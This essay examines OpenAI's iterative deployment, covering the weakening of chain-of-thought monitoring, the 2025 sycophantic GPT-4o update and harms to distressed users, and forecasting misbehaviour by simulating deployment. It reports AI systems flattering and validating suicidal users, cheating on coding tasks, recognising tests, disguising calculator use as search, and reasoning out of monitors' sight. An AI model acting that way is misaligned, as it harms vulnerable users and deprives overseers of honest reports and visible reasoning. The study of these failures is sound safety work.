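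Real plans are less orderly than this. An AI may correct a mistake and continue, which raises its chances of success, or a defender may notice an early step and block the rest. Danger also depends on what people connect to a model. A company that gives an AI control of its servers increases the possible damage without making the AI more capable, so test scores would not reflect the change.

### Reading what models write while they reason

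Reasoning models work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI model can read this text and flag signs that the first is planning to cheat or cause harm.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the appeal of monitoring a model's written reasoning in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Much of a reasoning model's ability comes from what it writes down. If training rewards only the result and ignores the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. Monitoring will miss bad behaviour that requires no written reasoning, but it can cover the extra ability that the reasoning provides. Pachocki called this monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods worked.

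OpenAI planned from the start to monitor its models' reasoning. When it launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable. It also wanted to stop competitors from training on the reasoning to copy the model.

Early results were encouraging for the continuity premise. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) looked for cheating on programming tasks by models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They found that reading a model's reasoning could work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could do the monitoring effectively, which suggested that people could use a model they already understood to oversee a stronger one.

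Researchers knew that the method might not last. In July 2025, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which presented it as a new and fragile opportunity. One of them, Tomek Korbak, later said that the field "got lucky". According to Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the method worked because current models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and are bad at suppressing information in it, even when told to. He listed four threats:

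- The reasoning might drift away from readable English.
- Developers might train directly on the reasoning.
- Training on other outputs might change the reasoning indirectly.
- Models might begin to reason in internal numbers instead of words.

OpenAI then set out to measure the problem. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues developed a set of tests and a score for how much a monitor could learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) described how the company used these tests to study the effects of longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and larger-scale pre-training. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so that others could check their own models.

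The outlook still seemed good in March 2026, when OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that cannot easily shape its own reasoning will have trouble hiding anything in it. OpenAI presented the research as part of iterative deployment.

OpenAI had also accidentally graded models' reasoning during some training runs, breaking its own rule for keeping that reasoning monitorable. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

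### Why the method began to weaken

By September 2026, Pachocki was writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing", although monitoring remained critical for studying the company's new Astra models.

First, models now work in more complicated settings than o1-preview did. Their reasoning is mixed with messages to people and other AIs and with the use of software tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models have become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, improved pre-training has made them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

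In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes more closely. The paper measured how well models could solve problems without written reasoning and how well they could control the reasoning they did write. Better pre-training and some changes in model design improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote, which OpenAI had found reassuringly poor eight months earlier. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, since a model may be able to hide its thinking without ever doing so. The paper nevertheless concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scaled them up.

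Critics blamed the decline in visible reasoning on OpenAI's choices as well as general progress. After a news report that the company was trying a technique in which models reveal less of their thinking, Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, accused it of approaching a safety red line. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers believed Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. She noted that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. Pachocki's essay, published the following day, acknowledged the decline in general terms, but the three reasons it gave did not include a deliberate design choice.

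### Whether the decline shows iteration working

The decline was gradual, and OpenAI noticed it while monitoring was still useful. Researchers had already identified most of the causes and built tests to track them. Yudkowsky and Soares may fear a method that fails without warning, but in this case there was plenty of warning. Developers can also apply the published tests to future models, so some of the work will outlast the method.

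OpenAI's main way of checking alignment began to lose its value about two years after its first reasoning model, and the company had no replacement ready. Pachocki hoped that further research would restore some of the readability of models' reasoning and combine monitoring with direct readings of a model's internal activity. Iteration requires developers to notice a problem and then fix it or stop before it becomes dangerous. OpenAI had noticed this problem, but Pachocki, who by then was calling for slowdowns across the industry, evidently doubted that developers moving at full speed would fix such problems or stop in time.

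Public release seems to have contributed little to the discovery. Researchers predicted the problem from how the models are built and trained, and OpenAI detected it with its own evaluations. Users could not have detected it because the company hid the full reasoning from them. Wider use also contributed to the decline by giving developers one reason to supervise how models communicate.

Chain-of-thought monitoring also complicates the comparison with a pause. As Pachocki noted, the method exists only because OpenAI made progress on reasoning models, which supports Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need frontier systems. The same progress then made the method less effective. Halting training once reasoning models existed would have given researchers more time to use the method while it worked, and to develop its successor on models whose reasoning they could still read. The March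 2025 document covers what a developer learns from each new model but leaves out the safety methods that may stop working when that model arrives.

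## 2025 and 2026: what OpenAI learned from harms to ChatGPT's users

OpenAI could have discovered the decline in chain-of-thought monitoring without any customers. ChatGPT's effects on its users are a better test of the premise that developers learn from deployment, because hundreds of millions of people bring it problems that OpenAI did not choose. Some of those people came to harm in 2025, and public use then led OpenAI to build tests it had lacked. But OpenAI's staff had raised several of the problems before the public encountered them.

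### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it praise almost anything. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

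The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

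To take an invented example, suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 6.3. The flattering answer overtakes it once approval counts for more than about 29%, and at 40% it leads by 7.2 to 6.4.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. They liked it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were more likely to come back every day.

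The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the update too, and said that it felt off. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over these testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI said the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

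Users complained immediately. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours, and the whole episode lasted five days.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too eager to please, and the March update was one of them. OpenAI kept that update to avoid losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The quick rollback therefore removed only the most obvious flattery. GPT-5, which was less validating, became the default model in August.

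OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one of 2 May, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure. The second was more useful to other developers because it described the changes in training and admitted that OpenAI had overruled its testers. In both, OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced without mentioning that it had a milder form of the same fault.

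OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch if a model had problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even if its metrics looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

This only partly supports the learning premise. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had already published rules that its models should avoid it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI did not need a public release to learn that flattery was possible or undesirable. It did learn that users' approval in a small trial was a poor guide to whether a model was good for them. It also recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a change in behaviour that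 no laboratory test would have shown.

### Users in mental distress

In March 2025, a month before the flattery update, Altman and other OpenAI executives received a series of strange emails. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

OpenAI did not know how common such conversations were because it was not looking for them. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Since early 2023 the company had trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to direct people to help, but it did not know reliably how often this failed.

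Some employees had seen the danger years before. Gretchen Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, when she worked on policy research at OpenAI, she tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She was also concerned about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's models to provide artificial friends.

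In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. The result was still a warning, and it came from recruited participants months before the emails.

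In August 2025, the law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed what it describes as the first wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI, for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died two weeks before the flattery update, so the problem predated the fault OpenAI corrected later that month.

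That August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, then many messages later give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. A test of only the first few replies would miss this. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls.

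According to Fortune (2025), seven more lawsuits in November accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, and four of the people in these cases had died by suicide. By then the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases do not show how many of the people would have had a crisis without the chatbot.

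In one of the November complaints, the family of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey directly attacks iterative deployment. According to a summary by Tech Justice Law, which acts for plaintiffs, the family alleges that OpenAI adopted a strategy of releasing powerful products and "learning from what happens", and that Lacey's death was a foreseeable result.

By December 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to stricter liability, or a service, as the company maintains. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October 2026. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI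 made unfounded claims of safety while releasing one model after another with too little testing.

These are allegations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgement, because initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

### How many people, and how much better the models became

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis. The numbers of people in the table are based on the Times's figure of 800 million weekly users.

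| Sign detected | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. The figures also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in distress anyway.

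The estimates are also uncertain because the conversations are rare. If 1,500 of a million users showed signs of suicidal intent, a detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. Only about 12% of its alerts would be right. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved.

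OpenAI had meanwhile updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians who wrote ideal answers, rated responses and advised on policy. It measured the results by estimating how often the model broke the company's guidelines in real conversations, asking clinicians to compare the model's answers with GPT-4o's, and running automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Subject | Fall in faulty answers in real use, against August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated test score, previous GPT-5 to new version |
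|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three measures improved for every subject, so the gains are unlikely to be due to a quirk of one test. The clinicians' ratings, the most independent of the three, showed the smallest improvement. Clinicians still found about half to three-fifths as many undesired answers as GPT-4o had given on similar difficult cases, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All the figures measure what the model wrote, not whether fewer people came to harm.

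An outside team that included Stanford psychiatrists also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though GPT-5 could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on its own new set of difficult long conversations.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. This is the episode's most lasting benefit, because the tests will apply to every later release. OpenAI made the change about seven months after the March emails and five years after Krueger's experiments.

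Commercial pressure worked against the safety changes. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had already learned from the flattery update that people might return more often to a model that was worse for them.

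By May 2026 OpenAI was also addressing warning signs spread over several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that are available to the chatbot for a limited time. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI gave no underlying rates for these tests, so the percentages do not show how often the model still failed.

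One of the newer lawsuits concerns a death that April, after the October improvements. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. If the allegations are accurate, the most serious kind of failure still occurred after the average rate of bad answers had fallen sharply.

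### Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing the videos. Users immediately made videos of copyrighted characters and dead public figures. On 3 October, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI would give rights holders more control over the use of their characters, moving towards an opt-in system. On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. jointly announced that OpenAI had paused depictions of King after users made disrespectful videos of him. OpenAI also let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask that Sora not depict them.

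Better tests before launch would have made little difference, because this was a failure of policy. The app already required a living person's permission before others could use their likeness, so OpenAI understood the problem and had chosen a looser rule for the dead. It changed that rule within about two weeks because of public anger. The new permissions lasted, but OpenAI could not recall copies of the videos that people had saved elsewhere.

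### Predicting a new model's faults from real conversations

The strongest evidence for the learning premise is a method that turns conversations with one model into a test of the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying information.
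2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

Developers usually test models on prompts they wrote themselves or chose for difficulty. Results on these prompts are a poor guide to how often a failure will occur, and models can also recognise the prompts as tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it identified 99% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so simulated conversations passed as real about as often as real ones did.

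OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers set their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. They examined three earlier releases in retrospect. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

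In 13 cases, the rate of a fault had changed at least 1.5-fold between models and the simulation could be compared with OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, was about as accurate as the simulation over all 20 categories. The researchers found no support for their hypothesis that the simulation would do better overall. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Those categories matter most for a launch, but a developer does not know beforehand which ones they will be.

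The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, which they expect engineers can reduce. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in these releases. Their method would have revealed it before GPT-5.1 went public, though one retrospective success is limited evidence that it would find the next new kind.

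OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If ChatGPT wrote a billion replies in a week, a fault slightly rarer than that would still occur almost 5,000 times. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The simulation also generates only one reply. The new model can respond at the end of a long conversation, but the earlier replies come from the old model, so the simulation would not show a new model gradually drawing somebody into a delusion over hundreds of messages. In early experiments, the researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But they were forecasting average rates of known faults, which might not reveal a slow deterioration that affects very few people.

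Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. So OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, its imitations were realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the real transcript did little better than chance. The experiment used 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own employees, so internal deployment can supply the data too.

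OpenAI acknowledged that outsiders have much less data, because laboratories usually cannot share private conversations. The researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose participants had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is accurate enough for a rough independent check, but the company that sells a model still has the best evidence about it.

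The method supports the learning premise because its data come from ordinary people using real products. But it also reduces the need to expose people to each new model, since the developer can find many common faults by replaying past conversations. The better the method works, the more it weakens the claim that only a release can reveal how a model will behave.

### Experimenting on the public

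In 2023, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected in The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* that most of ChatGPT's users never agreed to take part in a safety experiment. He imagined a pharmaceutical company that sold a drug with known safety problems and called this gradual iterative deployment. He argued that nobody would accept this, because a drug company must first show that its product is safe and effective in trials on volunteers who have given informed consent. He wanted AI companies to carry the same burden of proof.

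OpenAI argued in its March 2025 statement on safety that theory cannot predict every problem, so developers must go "beyond laboratory experiments" and test systems in the real world. People's reliance on ChatGPT for personal advice, for example, developed only as they used it.

But Mizrahi does not object to learning after release, and he notes that drug companies continue to study approved medicines in larger populations and over longer periods. He objects to skipping the earlier trials, and OpenAI's reply on that point is incomplete. Krueger found dangerous answers by asking questions herself, and the clinicians compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o by reading responses, without putting a patient at risk. OpenAI could have run both kinds of test before releasing GPT-4o.

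But a trial has to measure the right thing and be large enough. The people in the April A/B test liked the flattering model, and informed consent alone would not have changed their ratings. At the rates OpenAI estimated, a trial with 5,000 ordinary users would include three or four who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which might reveal a problem but would be far too few to measure it. Researchers could recruit vulnerable people and have clinicians supervise them, as medical researchers sometimes do, but the launch would be slower.

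OpenAI partly addresses the objection by planning early testing with volunteers and by replaying only conversations from users who permit it. But the users who permit replay have agreed only to the use of their data, and they have already been exposed to the earlier model's risks.

### Failures that are rare, hidden or irreversible

Iterative deployment worked fastest on the flattery update because millions of people encountered the fault, recognised it and complained, and OpenAI could restore an older model. Delusional conversations were more dangerous but took much longer to correct, because they were a tiny share of all conversations and many of the people involved were delighted with the chatbot and had no reason to report a fault. OpenAI could count these conversations only after it decided to look for them.

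OpenAI's experience with potential violence is more troubling. In August 2025 the company said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others, and might refer an imminent threat to the police. In February 2026 a mass shooting took place at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police about the shooter. According to complaints described by Edelson PC, the shooter had continued the same conversations on a second account. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian*, reported thirty further complaints from people present at the attack. OpenAI can revise its rules for contacting the police, but that cannot undo the first mistake, and events like this are too rare for the company to measure whether the new rules work.

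None of these harms required a more capable model. The flattery came from retraining GPT-4o, which had been on the market for almost a year, and OpenAI made the later repairs by retraining GPT-5. A pause only on training stronger models would have removed neither the danger nor the opportunity to learn from it. To prevent an episode like the one in April 2025, a rule would also have to cover updates to existing products.

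## 2022 to 2026: how far governments, schools and security teams used the time

OpenAI learned some lasting lessons from ChatGPT's harms, but the adaptation premise concerns how well everyone else prepares. People and institutions had four years to prepare between ChatGPT's launch and December 2026. Of the three things early releases might have given them, awareness of what AI can do came quickly, rules for its use came slowly, and working defences against its dangers came only in some places.

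### What it means for a society to adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it is available to a given extent. By this definition, a company adapts when it trains its staff to recognise AI-written phishing emails. Removing a dangerous skill from a model doesn't count as adaptation, because it changes the capability itself.

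In their account, somebody develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can interrupt the last three stages. Against phishing, for instance, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, limit how many employees can open sensitive files, or plant false documents so that a thief gains less from a break-in.

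To adapt deliberately, people have to repeatedly identify and assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep doing this. A public release helps mainly with the first step, by showing people what the technology does. The later steps need money, staff and legal authority, which a release does not supply. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

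Even the first step can begin before a release, because reports on computing power, tests of unreleased models and trials with a few users all give some warning. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that could find software flaws to become widely available. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release, but more for the time it gives society to put defences in place than for the exposure it provides.

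### Awareness

Public exposure to AI grew as ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a newsletter from early 2026, put regular users at one person in ten. By September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, equal to about one person in seven.

Surveys suggest that ChatGPT's first release affected public opinion most. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of American adults who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025, although the number of ChatGPT users had multiplied. The jump cannot be attributed to ChatGPT alone, because GPT-4, the pause letter and heavy news coverage all came in the same eight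 months, but it seems unlikely to have happened without a chatbot that people could try.

Concern is also a poor measure of understanding. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do "immense", and observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. After three years of releases, the company that had released the most AI systems did not believe the public knew what its technology could do. Using a free chatbot gives people little idea of a system that can work on a research problem for days.

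Pichai's recollections suggest that without ChatGPT, the public would probably have seen a similar product from Google or OpenAI within months. If every developer had kept its models private, people would have known far less about AI. The evidence on awareness therefore supports releasing some model to the public, but gives little support for releasing a stronger one every few months.

### Rules

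The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a release changing a law. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and set strict duties for uses such as screening job applicants. That approach suited programs built for one purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the company that trains it may not know what its customers will build.

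Member states had noticed this problem before ChatGPT appeared. The negotiating text they adopted in the Council of the EU in December 2022 already contained provisions on general-purpose AI, although it left the details for later. In June 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, the European Parliament added specific duties for developers of the large models behind such products. The final Act, passed in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with further duties for those that pose systemic risks. It presumes such risks in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. ChatGPT probably made these rules stricter and more detailed, but the EU would probably have regulated general-purpose models in some form anyway.

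The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026, 44 months after the launch. The rules for high-risk uses, which were not a response to ChatGPT, took even longer. They were due to apply in August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed them, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

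In the United States, California acted first. Its governor vetoed a bill on frontier models in 2024 and signed a narrower one in September 2025. That law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The federal government relied in 2026 on a voluntary testing framework and on export controls, which it used to restrict some releases.

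These laws are real adaptation, and lawmakers would have found them harder to write without products to examine. But the laws mostly require developers to assess, document and report risks. This gives authorities more information about a dangerous model but doesn't protect the hospital or power company that somebody might attack with it.

OpenAI's position on regulation also complicates its argument about adaptation. Its November 2025 recommendations called for minimal new regulatory burdens on almost all uses of AI at roughly that year's level of capability, and for sparing developers a patchwork of 50 state laws. A company can reasonably oppose particular laws, but it is harder to argue that releases are valuable because they give governments time to write rules while urging governments to write few.

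### Schools and elections

Schools encountered ChatGPT within days of its launch, so they have had as long as any institution to adjust. New York City, the country's largest school district, blocked it on school devices in January 2023 and lifted the restriction that May. In September 2026 the city banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles, the second-largest district, announced a moratorium covering all its students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

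The bans may be a considered response to experience, but a district might also impose one because it still has no reliable way to teach with AI.

Researchers need trials with working chatbots to find out how to teach with AI, so releases made some of this learning possible. Such trials do not require every student to have a chatbot at the same time. Researchers often test a teaching method by giving it to randomly chosen classes and comparing them with others, which is harder when pupils in the comparison group can use the same tool at home. A slower introduction could have produced better evidence about AI in schools.

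Concern about AI's effect on elections predates ChatGPT. OpenAI worried about misleading political text when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues listed possible defences as illustrations, without judging their merits. These included records of where a video came from, tools for detecting AI-made media, and rerunning an election if there is strong evidence of manipulation. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections.

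These defences depend on releases to different degrees. Before a particular model is built, a country can create a legal power to rerun elections affected by deception, because the power applies however the deception was made. Detection tools need samples of new models' output, but researchers with early access can collect those before public release, as they did with GPT-2.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

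A dangerous capability usually appears first in an expensive model that few organisations control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the period before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences.

Her argument starts from two trends in cost. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

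The length of a buffer depends on how fast the cost of training a model falls. Suppose a model able to disable a power grid costs $100 million to train, and the attackers who want one can spend $1 million. The cost must fall a hundredfold before they can train their own. That gives defenders four years if the cost falls tenfold every two years, as in the GPT-3 example, and two years if it falls tenfold every year. The buffer could end at any time if a thief steals the weights or a company publishes them.

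Toner therefore opposed indefinite efforts to stop such capabilities from spreading. The number of people to watch would keep growing until enforcement became both invasive and ineffective. She preferred to lengthen the buffer modestly and use it urgently. Developers could delay open versions of new capabilities, and researchers could forecast dangerous abilities earlier. Meanwhile, governments could stockpile protective equipment, improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks and help infrastructure operators rework their security. She offered these as examples and said she was not an expert in either field.

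This makes the adaptation premise more precise and means it no longer depends on the general public. The buffer is most useful while defenders have a capability and attackers do not. Releasing a model to everyone on its first day shortens that period unless the safeguards against misuse hold. A company that trains a model in secret also wastes the buffer, because defenders do not know what to prepare for. Restricting access to a model and warning about it publicly makes the best use of the buffer.

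A halt to training stronger models would delay the start of the next buffer, but it would not lengthen the buffer for a capability that already exists, since other developers could keep making cheaper copies. The delay matters because defenders may have to prepare for several threats at once. Toner was pessimistic about society's chances if multiple new forms of misuse arrived within a few years, together with economic disruption and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent AI. She also excluded AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience with others misusing tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

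### Software security as a test

In 2026, security teams had to use an adaptation buffer in practice. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April and shared it with selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that AI has since found software flaws faster than businesses and public agencies could repair them. The number of flaws disclosed during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

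After a flaw is disclosed, somebody has to write a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack people who have not updated. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had discovered an AI framework designed to automate this. Users therefore have to install each patch before attackers can exploit the flaw, and they suddenly had many more patches to install.

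Microsoft's monthly security releases covered an average of about 100 flaws before June, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's security unit Talos. September's release covered 975 and October's covered 1,415.

The number of flaws that attackers use has grown much more slowly than the number published. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, compared Talos's figures for all published flaws, which rose 105% in a year, with additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks, which rose 37%. These figures imply that the share of published flaws reaching the list fell by about a third (1.37 ÷ 2.05 = 0.67). Attackers had used three of the 975 flaws Microsoft patched in September before the patches came out, and one of the 1,415 it patched in October. They may have used more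 since, because attackers can learn about flaws from the patches.

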